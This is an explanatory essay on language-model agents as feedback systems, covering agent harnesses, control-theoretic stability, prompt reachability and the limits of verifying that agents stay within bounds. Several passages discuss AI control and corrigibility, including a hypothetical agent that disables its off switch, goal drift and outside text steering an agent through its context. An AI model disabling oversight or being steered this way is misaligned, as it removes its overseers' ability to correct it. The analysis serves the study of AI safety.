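# Language models as goal-directed systems: how acting over time differs from answering once, and how far such systems can be kept within bounds

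## Single answers and feedback loops: the basic distinction

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers fit its numerical parameters, called weights, to a very large collection of writing, and the resulting program can answer questions, translate and write software. People use such models in two ways. They can type a question and get a single answer, which ends the exchange. Or they can use software that runs the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in its output, such as opening a file or sending an email, and returns the results as new input until a task is done. A model that runs in this second way is an agent, and whatever it acts on and observes (files, websites, customers, a simulation) is its environment. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between a model,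 which gives output only in response to specific input, and an agent, which takes autonomous actions on its environment to achieve specific goals.

The people responsible for an agent usually have in mind limits, or bounds, on what it may do and what may result. Somebody can read a single answer and decide whether it respects these bounds before anyone acts on it. An agent, however, may take several hundred actions before anybody looks, and each action can change the situation it faces next.

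### How a model produces one answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and appends it to the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight to Boston. Generating the reply, which asks whether morning or afternoon would suit, takes eleven passes through the model. The weights stay the same throughout, while the sequence grows by one token with each pass.

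Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a reply has reached "Morning or", that "after" comes next with probability 0.6, and that "noon" then follows with probability 0.95. The continuation "afternoon" has probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The same multiplication works for every possible answer, so the weights and the decoding rule together define a single mapping from prompts to probability distributions over answers. The same prompt can yield different answers on different days, but they all come from the same distribution.

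An input-output model of a system gives the output for each input, or the probability of each possible output, but doesn't describe what the output changes. This is enough for many purposes. For example, an examiner can ask a language model a thousand questions in any order and average the marks, because no answer affects the next question. If the output is an instruction to book the 9:40 flight and software acts on it, the input-output model is still accurate but omits the resulting charge to the customer's card.

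### Running the model in a loop

The software that turns a model into an agent is called a harness. It runs the loop, supplies the tools and determines what text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness adds this request to the end of a longer text that already contains general instructions, a list of tools, a note on file permissions and the name of the current folder. This whole text is the context. The model runs on it and outputs some reasoning, followed by a request for a command that prints the README. The model can only produce tokens, so the harness executes the command and appends both the request and the file's contents to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and can now output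 an edit that fits the file. This repeats until the model outputs no tool request, only a message telling the user that the diagram is in place. When the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, the loop starts again. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

Nothing inside the model carries over from one round to the next. Codex sends the whole history with every request, so an agent's memory at step 40 of what happened at step 3 is text that the harness has sent again. If each round adds about the same amount, Codex sends 820 rounds' worth of text over forty rounds. Reusing earlier computation avoids most of the repeated processing, but the history must still fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Bolin notes that an agent could use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in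 a single turn. Codex therefore compacts the history when it passes a certain length, replacing it with a shorter version. Whatever the shorter version leaves out can no longer influence what the agent does, unless the agent comes across it again.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the loop in two lines:

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation that comes back. The language model supplies the policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each context. The harness largely determines f, the rule that produces the next context. In control engineering terms, the context is the state and the observation is the feedback. The environment also has a state, and the agent sees only part of it. For example, another program may have changed a file a minute ago without the change appearing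 in the context. In the definition given by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, the policy depends on the history of observations because the true state is hidden.

The goal is harder to identify. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a reward function scores each action, and the best policy maximises the expected total, with later rewards counting for less. A coding agent usually has no such score. Its goal is stated in a sentence near the beginning of its context, and experiments are needed to determine whether that sentence still guides its behaviour hundreds of steps later.

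The policy in these equations is the same kind of mapping as before, and putting a model in a loop does not alter its weights. But after the first round, its inputs are partly consequences of its own earlier outputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe how this causes trouble for a model trained only to imitate recorded expert actions. The recordings never show how the world responds to the model's own small mistakes. In use, the model meets situations that differ from those in the recordings, and the difference grows with every step.

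Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tried to measure how much the harness, the software around the model, matters. They ran three models under three harnesses on 100 software-repair tasks, twice for each combination, with at most 50 steps per task. The plainest harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The fullest had all three and could also return to an earlier state. Moving from the plainest to the fullest raised the share of solved tasks by 8.5 percentage points for two of the models and by 13 for the third. Swapping models under the same harness changed the share by only 2.5 to 5 points. The comparison favours the harness, because the team picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and harnesses that differed by design, and they do not claim that the ratio between the two effects holds generally.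 Still, with the model's weights fixed, the harness made a large difference to what the agent achieved, which a test of the bare model would have missed.

### A room at 20 degrees

A heated room is a simpler example of how feedback works. The room should be at 20 degrees and loses 2 degrees per time step. Let e be the error, 20 minus the actual temperature. With no heating, e grows by 2 each step, and the room falls from 20 degrees to zero in ten steps.

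Now install a device that reads a thermometer and changes the temperature by K times the error, heating when the room is too cold and cooling when it is too warm. This is the standard feedback rule that Wang and colleagues quote, in which the correction is proportional to the gap between target and measurement. The error at the next step is

e′ = e + 2 − Ke = (1 − K)e + 2

With K = 0.5 and a room that starts at the right temperature, the error runs 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and approaches 4, where the heater adds exactly the 2 degrees that the room loses. The room settles at 16 degrees, 4 degrees below the target. With a stronger correction, K = 1, the error stays at only 2. With K = 2.5 the error runs 2, −1, 3.5, −3.25, 6.875, −8.3125, so the room alternates between too cold and too hot, and the swings grow without limit.

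The error has a balance point at 2/K, and its distance from that point is multiplied by (1 − K) at every step. The distance shrinks when K is between 0 and 2 and grows when K is above 2 or below 0. A negative K corresponds to a heater wired backwards, which cools a cold room. With K = −0.5, the error goes 2, 5, 9.5, which is worse than having no device.

A feedback loop can keep an error within bounds or amplify it. As an example of amplification, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes a hypothetical machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further and misses. The paper compares the machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

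It is fair to ask why the room needs a thermometer at all. A device that blindly added 2 degrees per step would hold the room at exactly 20, which beats the 16 of the feedback device. This is open-loop control: the action does not depend on the result. It works as long as the loss really is 2 degrees. If somebody opens a window and the loss rises to 3, the blind device falls behind by another degree every step, while the feedback device with K = 0.5 settles at an error of 6. Feedback is worth having because of the disturbances nobody planned for. (Real rooms lose heat more slowly as they cool, so even the blind device would level off eventually. Control theory has general results on when a loop settles, and they depend on this kind of detail.)

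Language models can also show amplifying feedback. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) reports an experiment with models that keep learning while they run. When a model with 125 million parameters updated itself on text it had generated, its average prediction error on six books rose from 3.35 to 6.39. When the generator of that text stayed fixed, the error rose only to 3.44. A model six times larger did worse under the full loop, with its error rising from 2.79 to 8.94. The fixed-generator condition makes the result convincing because the model still updated itself, but most of the rise disappeared. The numbers do not apply to ordinary agents, because only their context changes while their weights stay fixed.

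### What makes a task open-ended

The room has one quantity to watch and one thing to adjust. Agents often work on open-ended tasks, in which nobody has fixed in advance the steps, the length or the situations that may arise. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends the product's persistent goals for work in which the next step depends on what turns up along the way, such as reproducing a test that fails only some of the time. Nobody can list the steps of such work beforehand. A model may also produce ten lines of intermediate reasoning or ten thousand before it acts, and the run stops when the output contains no further action or when the harness cuts it off.

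Testing every case is impractical when a system acts over many steps. If each action can return any of ten materially different results, a run of 50 steps can unfold in 10⁵⁰ ways. Amo Alonso and Pavone conclude that training cannot cover in advance all the circumstances on which proper behaviour depends, and that a system needs correction while it runs.

That conclusion depends on being able to measure the error. A thermometer does this for the room, but no instrument measures how far a half-finished investigation is from its goal. Zhang and colleagues define a stable run as one in which the expected distance to the set of goal-consistent states never increases, and they leave the measure of distance to be chosen for each task. For a coding task, the number of failing tests might serve, if the tests are good. It is hard to find a measure for a task like "find out why sales fell". OpenAI advises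 making the task less open, with a goal that is bigger than one prompt and smaller than an open-ended backlog, and with instructions on what must not change and when to stop.

### Does rereading one's own output count as a loop?

Writers on language models disagree about what "closed loop" means, starting with whether token-by-token generation is one. The model takes its own earlier output as input at every step, so the process is a closed loop on a broad definition.

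*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Worley, 2024) broadly defines a system as closed-loop if its outputs come back as inputs. One of its examples is a language model whose weights stay fixed while memory or context modifies its behaviour. Such a system can look open at one level of description and be closed at another. Machine-learning researchers had already used similar language. *Autoregressive Text Generation Beyond Feedback Loops* (Schmidt, Mandt and Hofmann, 2019) calls a model's dependence on its own past predictions "autoregressive feedback". In a comment under Worley's post, Reynolds objected that a model whose output merely returns to its context is only autoregressive. On this narrower view, a closed loop also requires the output to be evaluated against some objective, and the evaluation must come back as input.

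Both meanings were in use eighty years earlier. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that engineers used "feed-back" both when part of a machine's output returned as input, as in an amplifier, and when the machine's remaining distance from a goal controlled its behaviour. Rosenblueth's group adopted the second meaning because they wanted to explain purpose.

Recent papers differ on what makes a system closed-loop. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) requires only that each decision depend on the updated history of interaction. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a much stricter arrangement, in which a program measures how difficult a passage is to read, compares the result with a target band and has the passage revised until it falls within the band or reaches the limit on rounds. Amo Alonso and Pavone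 call token-by-token generation an open-loop controller because each token is a local choice made without any signal about how the whole text turns out. They call the loop between model and world closed, but say it contains no controller until somebody steers it towards a goal. Zhang and colleagues label their plainest harness "open-loop", even though it also allowed agents up to 50 steps.

Part of the disagreement is about whether anything new enters the system. Nothing new enters when a model rereads its own tokens. The product formula above already includes every rereading, and the prompt alone fixes the distribution of answers. Mistakes can still accumulate, since a wrong token stays in the sequence and affects all the later ones, but an input-output description covers that too. When a computer returns the result of a command, however, the next input depends on facts that were in neither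 the prompt nor the weights. Predicting the final outcome then requires a description of the environment as well as of the model. This difference makes it sensible to use the term "closed loop" only for systems in which the results of earlier actions come back from an environment and influence later ones.

The other part is whether the returning information corrects anything, and here Reynolds has a point. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", the tendency of language models to repeat an earlier plan without taking in the tool result. Such an agent receives feedback but behaves like the heater without a thermometer. Still, requiring a separate evaluation would make the definition too narrow. A compiler error is not a score against the user's objective, yet an agent that then repairs the faulty line has corrected itself. Any comparison with the goal may happen inside the model's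 computation, where an observer can't identify it. It seems better to treat explicit evaluation as an optional feature of a closed loop. Worley, in a reply under the post, likewise says that some systems are more closed than others because they get more information back and make more use of it.

Some products now add an evaluation step. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a completion condition. A model checks the condition after each turn, and another turn begins if it has not been met. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, describes a similar command in Codex, which keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. In both cases a language model does the evaluation, so the evaluation is open to many of the same faults as the work.

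### What different kinds of evidence can show

Scoring a model's answers to separate questions gives little evidence of how an agent will behave after several hundred steps, in a situation it helped create. Researchers have studied this in several ways, and the results differ in which conclusions they can support.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. The rule that K must lie between 0 and 2 is a small example. A real system may not meet the assumptions; a real heater, for instance, has a maximum output, which the rule ignores. Amo Alonso and Pavone contrast guarantees that come with stated conditions under which they can fail with benchmarks, which measure typical behaviour on a fixed set of tests that developers can overfit.

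Controlled experiments can identify causes because the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest steady. On public leaderboards, Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved 45.9% of one set of software tasks under one harness and 55.4% under another. But different teams had built those harnesses, which differed in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran their own grid of experiments. Experiments are poor at measuring rare events. If an agent breaks no rule in 100 independent runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 3,000 violations a day over 100,000 daily runs.

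Long simulations give slow changes time to develop, and researchers can rerun them. Li and colleagues point out that real-world trials are costly, sometimes dangerous and impossible to reproduce exactly, while hand-built simulations cover only a limited range of scenarios. Real customers in a field trial do things no designer thought of, but researchers often run the trial only once, so they cannot tell whether a result reflects a tendency or an accident.

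Records of everyday use show which tasks people hand over to agents and how often they step in. They are poor evidence about causes, since users choose the tasks and tend to give agents more freedom where things have gone well. An incident report establishes that a certain failure can happen, but not how often it does. The AI Incident Database holds more than 1,200 reports by Amo Alonso and Pavone's count, and nobody has a matching count of the times nothing went wrong.

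Tests of a safeguard measure how many forbidden actions it stops and how much legitimate work it blocks. The results hold for the attempts that the testers thought to include.

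## What control theory says about language-model agents

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a desired state while disturbances push it away. The rule for the heated room is a small part of it. The theory spread beyond engineering through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener formalised in 1948. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) recount in *When control meets large language models* that Wiener identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulation, and that this idea guided the design of adaptive machines such as William Ross Ashby's homeostat. Several groups are now applying control theory to language-model agents, hoping to find out when an agent will stay on its task.

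### Variety and the two-level loop

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve. The variety V of a system is the logarithm of its number of distinguishable states. Wang and colleagues state the law for an environment E, a regulator R and the result E′ that remains after regulation:

V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

Suppose the environment turns a dial to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a regulator has to bring it back to 0. A regulator that can turn the dial back by any amount succeeds every time. If it can only turn the dial back by 0 or by 4, its best policy is to leave positions 0 to 3 alone and move positions 4 to 7 down by 4, which leaves four possible final positions. In base-2 logarithms, the environment has variety 3, the regulator 1 and the result 2, so the law of requisite variety holds with equality. A regulator with all eight moves does no better if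 its sensor reports only "upper half" or "lower half", because it can distinguish only two cases.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a requirement on agents. The range of actions an agent can produce and the range of situations it can tell apart must each be at least as large as the variety of the environment. A coding agent that can only edit text cannot repair a broken build system, however well it reasons. Lacking the proper command can also be dangerous, because the agent may try a risky workaround.

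The law is less strict in practice. The dial example requires several responses because each move sends different starting positions to different final positions. If the dial had a button that reset it to 0 from anywhere, one response would be enough. Agents often have responses like this. Restarting a program fixes many unrelated faults, and asking a person for help resolves even more. The inequality can rarely be calculated, because nobody can count the distinguishable states of an open-ended task, but it is useful as a warning that an agent may lack tools or information.

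Homeostasis is the capacity to keep essential quantities within limits. The physiologist Walter Cannon described it in the body, and Ashby gave it a mathematical form. If x(t) is the state at time t and Ω is the region of acceptable states, homeostasis means that x(t) stays in Ω for all t ≥ 0. The state may vary within Ω, and correction starts when it nears the edge.

Ashby also proposed two loops that run at different speeds. The fast loop keeps the state inside Ω. The slow loop acts when the state keeps leaving Ω, and in Wang and colleagues' account it changes Ω itself. For example, a thermostat may have to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees, but in a hard winter the room stays at 17 even with the heater running day and night. A slow process could change the goal by lowering the range to between 16 and 18, or it could keep the goal and change only the means by switching to a bigger heater.

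Wang and colleagues want a coding agent's harness to restate the goal every 20 to 50 steps and list finished items, pending items and failing checks. This fast loop should counter goal drift, the gradual departure from an assigned goal. If the list of failing checks does not shrink over several checkpoints, the slow loop reformulates the goal or calls in a person.

A slow loop of this kind gives the agent a legitimate way to change its own task. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent assigned to study the theoretical limits of language-model reasoning drifts into prompt-engineering benchmarks through steps that each look sensible. They would accept a new research question only with evidence that the old one was badly posed, and with explicit confirmation. It seems safer to leave that confirmation to a person than to the model that proposed the change.

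The paper most strongly recommends that the harness keep simple statistics on recent actions, so that it can detect when an agent repeats the same failed edit or clicks the same dead button. It calls this the most valuable improvement, and the one that takes the least effort, in all three areas it considers: coding, computer use and automated research. That is plausible, but this is a position paper and reports no experiments. Cybernetics gives a reason to have checkpoints, but the proposed interval of 20 to 50 steps doesn't follow from any of its laws.

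### Being in control of an outcome

The same laws appear in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), in which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues try to define control. They object that discussions of AI risk often use "loss of control" to mean that human oversight no longer constrains an AI system, which leaves control undefined. On their definition, someone is in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or an honest lottery, because winning is possible but not reliable.

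Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it, and they give four requirements. First, the entity must be able to set goals and reset them later. A shop owner who uses an agent to order stock fails this requirement if she cannot change the agent's instructions during a run. Second, the system needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which it lacks if the sales figures reach her a month late. Third, the system needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to handle the problems that can arise. It lacks this if she can only switch the agent off when the problem is one bad supplier. Fourth, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal, and they are not if the agent pursues low prices while she wants reliable deliveries.

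On this view, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such a court loses control because the variety of what it must deal with has outgrown its capacity, even though nothing has taken it over. People could also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system involved.

Chin and colleagues' definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time may give its owner enough control over a newsletter but not over a payroll. The four requirements are therefore a good checklist for finding out why control failed, but they don't include a threshold for deciding whether it did.

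### What a system may change while it runs

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study what happens to a feedback loop when an AI system can change parts of it during operation. They consider four things the system might change: the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow that connects the components, and the goal. Memory, tool results and messages from people influence these changes but are not among the four.

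Eslami and Yu define agency as authority over any of these four while the system runs, and autonomy as the ability to act without outside intervention under a fixed arrangement. A factory robot that works unattended by one fixed rule is fully autonomous but has no agency in this sense. They distinguish five levels of agency, each including the powers of the levels below it.

| Level | What the system may change while running | Kind of dynamics |
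|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Varying over time |
| 3 | Its choice among existing strategies or tools | Switched |
| 4 | The connections between its components | Hybrid, with jumps in structure |
| 5 | Its objectives and design | Hybrid, with an evolving design |

Eslami and Yu place a language model's reasoning and retrieval at level 2 and its tool calls at level 3. The coding agents described earlier choose among tools, so they reach at least level 3. An agent that carries out Wang and colleagues' slow loop by itself would be at level 5. At that level, a stable system can still settle on an objective that nobody wanted. Eslami and Yu therefore confine new goals and designs to an admissible set, which people fix before deployment.

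### Two stable strategies that fail together

Level 3 already brings a danger that tests of each strategy alone would miss. Take a state made of two numbers, x and y, which should both go to zero. Two strategies update it at every step:

A₁ = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]

A₂ = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]

Under A₁ the new x is 0.5x + 2y and the new y is 0.5y. Under A₂ the new x is 0.5x and the new y is 2x + 0.5y. Each strategy is stable. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, A₁ alone gives (2, 0.5), (2, 0.25), (1.5, 0.125), (1, 0.06) and (0.63, 0.03), and the state keeps shrinking towards zero. The value of x rises at first because y feeds into it, but y halves at each step and soon adds little.

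Now alternate the strategies at every step. The state runs (0, 1), (2, 0.5), (1, 4.25), (9, 2.13), (4.5, 19.06). Every switch comes just when one number is large, and the new strategy feeds twice that number into the other. Multiplying the matrices gives the effect of one pair of steps:

A₂A₁ = [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]]

The larger eigenvalue of this matrix is about 4.5, so the state eventually grows by about that factor with each pair. After ten pairs, the state is more than three million times as large.

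The system becomes stable if it switches strategies less often. If it holds each strategy for two steps, a full cycle still multiplies the state by 4.1, and with three steps the factor is 2.3. With four steps it is 1.008, so the state still grows slightly. With five steps the factor falls to 0.39 and the state shrinks toward zero, because each strategy has had time to undo the temporary growth it causes.

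The time a system stays with one strategy before switching is its dwell time. To find a safe value in general, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is a measure of distance from the target that shrinks while a strategy is in use. Suppose this measure shrinks at rate γ, and a switch can raise it by at most a factor ν because each strategy has its own measure. Over a period T with one switch every τ seconds, the measure changes by at most

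e^(−γT) · ν^(T/τ)

It shrinks if the average time between switches, τ, is greater than ln ν / γ. A system may occasionally switch in quick succession if it later waits long enough between switches to keep the average above this threshold.

### A shared budget for adaptation, delay and switching

Eslami and Yu's main result is that changes other than switching reduce the same margin. If a controller also adapts its parameters at speed ρ, the guaranteed rate at which the measure shrinks falls from γ to γ − Lρ, where L reflects how strongly the changing parameters affect the measure. The required dwell time rises to ln ν / (γ − Lρ), so a system that adapts faster has to switch less often.

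Delay can also make a system unstable, as the heated room shows. With K = 1.5 and an up-to-date thermometer, the error runs 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and settles near 1.33. If the thermometer reading is one step old, the error runs 2, 4, 3, −1, −3.5, 0, 7.25, 9.25 and swings ever more widely. K is the same in both cases, but in the second each correction is based on an outdated reading. An agent's delays include the time it spends reasoning, retrieving information and waiting for tools, which Eslami and Yu add together.

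For the full system they derive a sufficient condition for stability, which they call a stability budget. Leaving out changes to the design, and treating changes of workflow as switches, it reads

γ > Lρ + βD + ln ν / τ

where D is the longest total delay and β its cost per second. In their example γ is 0.609, L is 0.8, β is 2.5 and ν is 2.2. An adaptation speed of 0.31 then uses about 0.25 of the budget. So does a delay of a tenth of a second, and so does a switch every 3.2 seconds. Any two of these fit within 0.609, but all three together cost 0.75 and the guarantee is gone. Three teams could each test their own component, find it safe, and still deliver an unsafe whole. Eslami and Yu note that in a system of several agents, no single agent may have the information to check the sum.

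Eslami and Yu also offer a way to enforce the dwell time, called hysteresis. The system changes strategy only after a score crosses a threshold on one side of zero, and it changes back only after the score crosses a second threshold on the other side. If the thresholds are 0.5 and −0.5 and the score moves by at most 0.1 per step, at least ten steps must pass between switches. By analogy, a coding agent could have a rule against dropping a repair plan at the first failed test, though Eslami and Yu do not study such an agent. An agent that keeps switching between two plans, each of which would work if completed, may undo half of one every time it returns to the other.

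Eslami and Yu's simulations use small linear systems without a language model, and they support the theory only in part. Without delay or adaptation, the theorem guarantees stability for dwell times above 1.30 seconds. The paper's text puts the simulated boundary near 1.2 seconds, which is consistent with the theorem, but the caption of the same plot puts it near 1.35, which would mean that some of the guaranteed cases fail. In the equations as printed, the adapting parameter responds to the state but never affects it, so these runs cannot show that fast adaptation causes instability. Eslami and Yu also call an overdrawn budget a reliable early sign of instability, based on one stable run and one unstable run, but their theorem shows only that a balanced budget implies stability. The worked matrices above support the point about switching better than the simulations do.

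### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Earlier work treated the language model itself as the system to be controlled. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) studied which outputs a model can be made to produce by putting a prompt of at most k tokens before a fixed text. These outputs form the reachable set. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and desired outputs if at most a fraction ε of those outputs lies outside the reachable set.

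Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia. They tested three models of the time, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They succeeded in more than 97% of cases when the target was the true next token, and in at least 85% when it was one of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. When they drew targets evenly from the most to the least likely tokens, they reached 46% of them with Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely. These percentages are lower limits, since a search can miss a prompt that exists.

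They also proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the component of a model in which tokens exchange information. An output is out of reach if the fixed text pulls the layer away from it by more than a threshold. The threshold grows in proportion to the length of the prompt and shrinks as the fixed text gets longer, because its denominator contains a positive term for every token of that text. Within one layer, a goal statement of constant length can therefore offset less and less of a growing history. That fits the worry about goal drift, but the theorem doesn't extend to a whole model, which has many layers.

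Bhargava and colleagues' experiments stopped after one output token and left out the software around the model. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a plain-language companion to their work, criticises benchmarks that also leave out this software. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) moved on to conversations in *GenCtrl*. Their method samples many inputs and records the resulting values of a measured property, such as the length or formality of a text. The number of samples needed does not depend on how the model works. For a property with ten possible values, 104 random inputs are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every value that turns up at least 5% of the time from a given starting text. They then repeat this for many starting texts and keep the values reachable from nearly all of them.

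One experiment tested whether three small models could write a story with a requested formality score between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the next message gave the model the requested score and the score its story had obtained. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models could be brought to every level of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot the target, although the feedback contained everything needed to correct the error. Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. On easier tasks, such as producing an even number, Gemma3-4B was almost perfect.

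All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, property and starting texts. The overshooting is still the most instructive result for agents, because it shows that a closed loop can fail to converge even with an accurate error signal. A large reachable set lets a developer steer a model with a few tokens, but it may let a stranger do the same, because any web page an agent opens becomes part of its context.

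### An error that nobody can bound

The most serious objection to applying control theory to language models is that its theorems need a state, a measure of distance and a limit on errors, and a language model has none of these in usable form. Its state is a sequence of tokens that grows with every step. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which tries to apply control theory to a model's internal activity, says that measures of distance in language are poorly defined. It also reviews a 2023 proof by Soatto and colleagues that language models are controllable in a "space of meanings", and notes that the proof relies on idealised assumptions.

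In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) surveyed language models in robots, vehicles, power grids and communication networks, and found almost no proofs of stability for the combined systems. They describe the output error of a language model as "neither small nor well-characterized". A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, so its probabilities don't show how often it errs.

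Their answer is to make the model a slow supervisor that chooses targets and settings, while a conventional controller with proven stability runs the fast loop. Suppose a language model sets the thermostat in the heated room, with K = 0.5. If its settings are never wrong by more than 3 degrees, the room never ends up more than 3 degrees from where correct settings would have put it. If nobody knows how wrong the settings can be, this argument gives no limit on the room's error. But if the thermostat accepts only settings between 16 and 22, the possible harm is limited whatever the model does. Du and Chan collect more refined versions of this idea, including safety filters that change a command that would take the system out of a safe set.

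This works well for a machine that already has a reliable controller and a few numbers to adjust. They find that guarantees weaken as the model controls the machine more directly. The usual proofs apply in full when a model writes control code that engineers verify before use, but essentially none apply when it outputs a robot's movements itself.

An agent that edits files and writes to customers is closer to the robot. It usually has no proven controller underneath, and its possible mistakes don't lie on a scale from 16 to 22. Eslami and Yu set the ambiguity of language to zero in their equations, and they concede that their constants may be hard to establish for decisions made by language models. Until somebody can estimate γ or ν for such an agent, its designers can use the budget inequality to see which changes compete with one another, but not how many of them the agent can tolerate.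 Designers can already pick out single quantities that ordinary software can limit. A payment system with a cap of £500 a day will enforce that cap even if the model's error has no known bound, though it doesn't limit what the agent writes in its emails.

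## Proofs about the limits of guaranteeing behaviour indefinitely

A spending cap rules out one kind of violation, but the people responsible for an agent often want a guarantee that covers everything it does for as long as it runs. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use results from theoretical computer science to argue that such guarantees are impossible. Their theorems are easy to overstate, because each depends on what counts as a guarantee and which systems the guarantee must cover.

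### The halting argument

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to run a script and delete a folder once the script finishes. Whether the agent ever deletes the folder depends on whether the script finishes. Many scripts clearly finish and others clearly loop forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "never halts". The procedure would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist.

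*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this to corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. For any program P, one can build an agent that only simulates P unless P halts, in which case it performs a forbidden action, such as disabling its off switch. This agent eventually misbehaves if and only if P halts. A procedure that could decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result still holds if the procedure can consult the records of an oversight scheme such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge, provided that the agents can consult those records too.

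The theorem shows that no single procedure works for all agents, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent whose only tool reads the clock cannot delete a folder.

### Checking a limited number of steps

The problem is easier if the guarantee only has to cover a fixed number of steps, H. A tester can run the agent for H steps in a simulated environment, repeat this many times and count the runs with a violation. Nayebi proves that the work stays manageable as H grows. The precision of the estimate depends on how many runs the tester samples, not on how many runs are possible.

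After 300 runs without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would have only about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing them all cleanly. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be about 3%. At the same confidence level, it takes about 3,000 clean runs to support a rate below 0.1%, and about 3 million to support a rate below one in a million.

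This is weaker than Nayebi's own definition of safety, which requires the chance of a violation within H steps to be exactly zero. The test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate is below one quarter, so an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of ten would normally pass. A stricter threshold and more runs would improve the test, but no finite number of runs can distinguish a rate of zero from every small positive rate.

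The estimate also applies only to situations like those in the sample. Three hundred runs with polite customers are weak evidence of how the agent will behave with a customer who is trying to trick it. A fault that appears only after step H will never show up in the sample.

### How small risks add up

An agent in long use gets many chances to break a rule. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, call these chances safety-critical opportunities. For example, an agent that must ask before deleting emails has one each time it is about to delete some. Let hₖ be the hazard at opportunity k, meaning the probability of a violation there, given everything that has happened so far and no violation yet. To get through n opportunities, the agent must get through the first, then the second, and so on. If every hazard is at least e, then

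P(no violation in n opportunities) ≤ (1 − e)ⁿ

and the chance of at least one violation is at least 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. It passes 50% at the 693rd opportunity. The opportunities don't need to be independent, because each hazard already takes the earlier history into account.

The same arithmetic shows that a clean test is weak evidence about long use. After 300 runs without a violation, a violation rate of 0.9% per run still cannot be ruled out at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 300 runs would have a 93% chance of containing at least one violation.

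*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that a single failure can also spread if a system copies itself or influences others.

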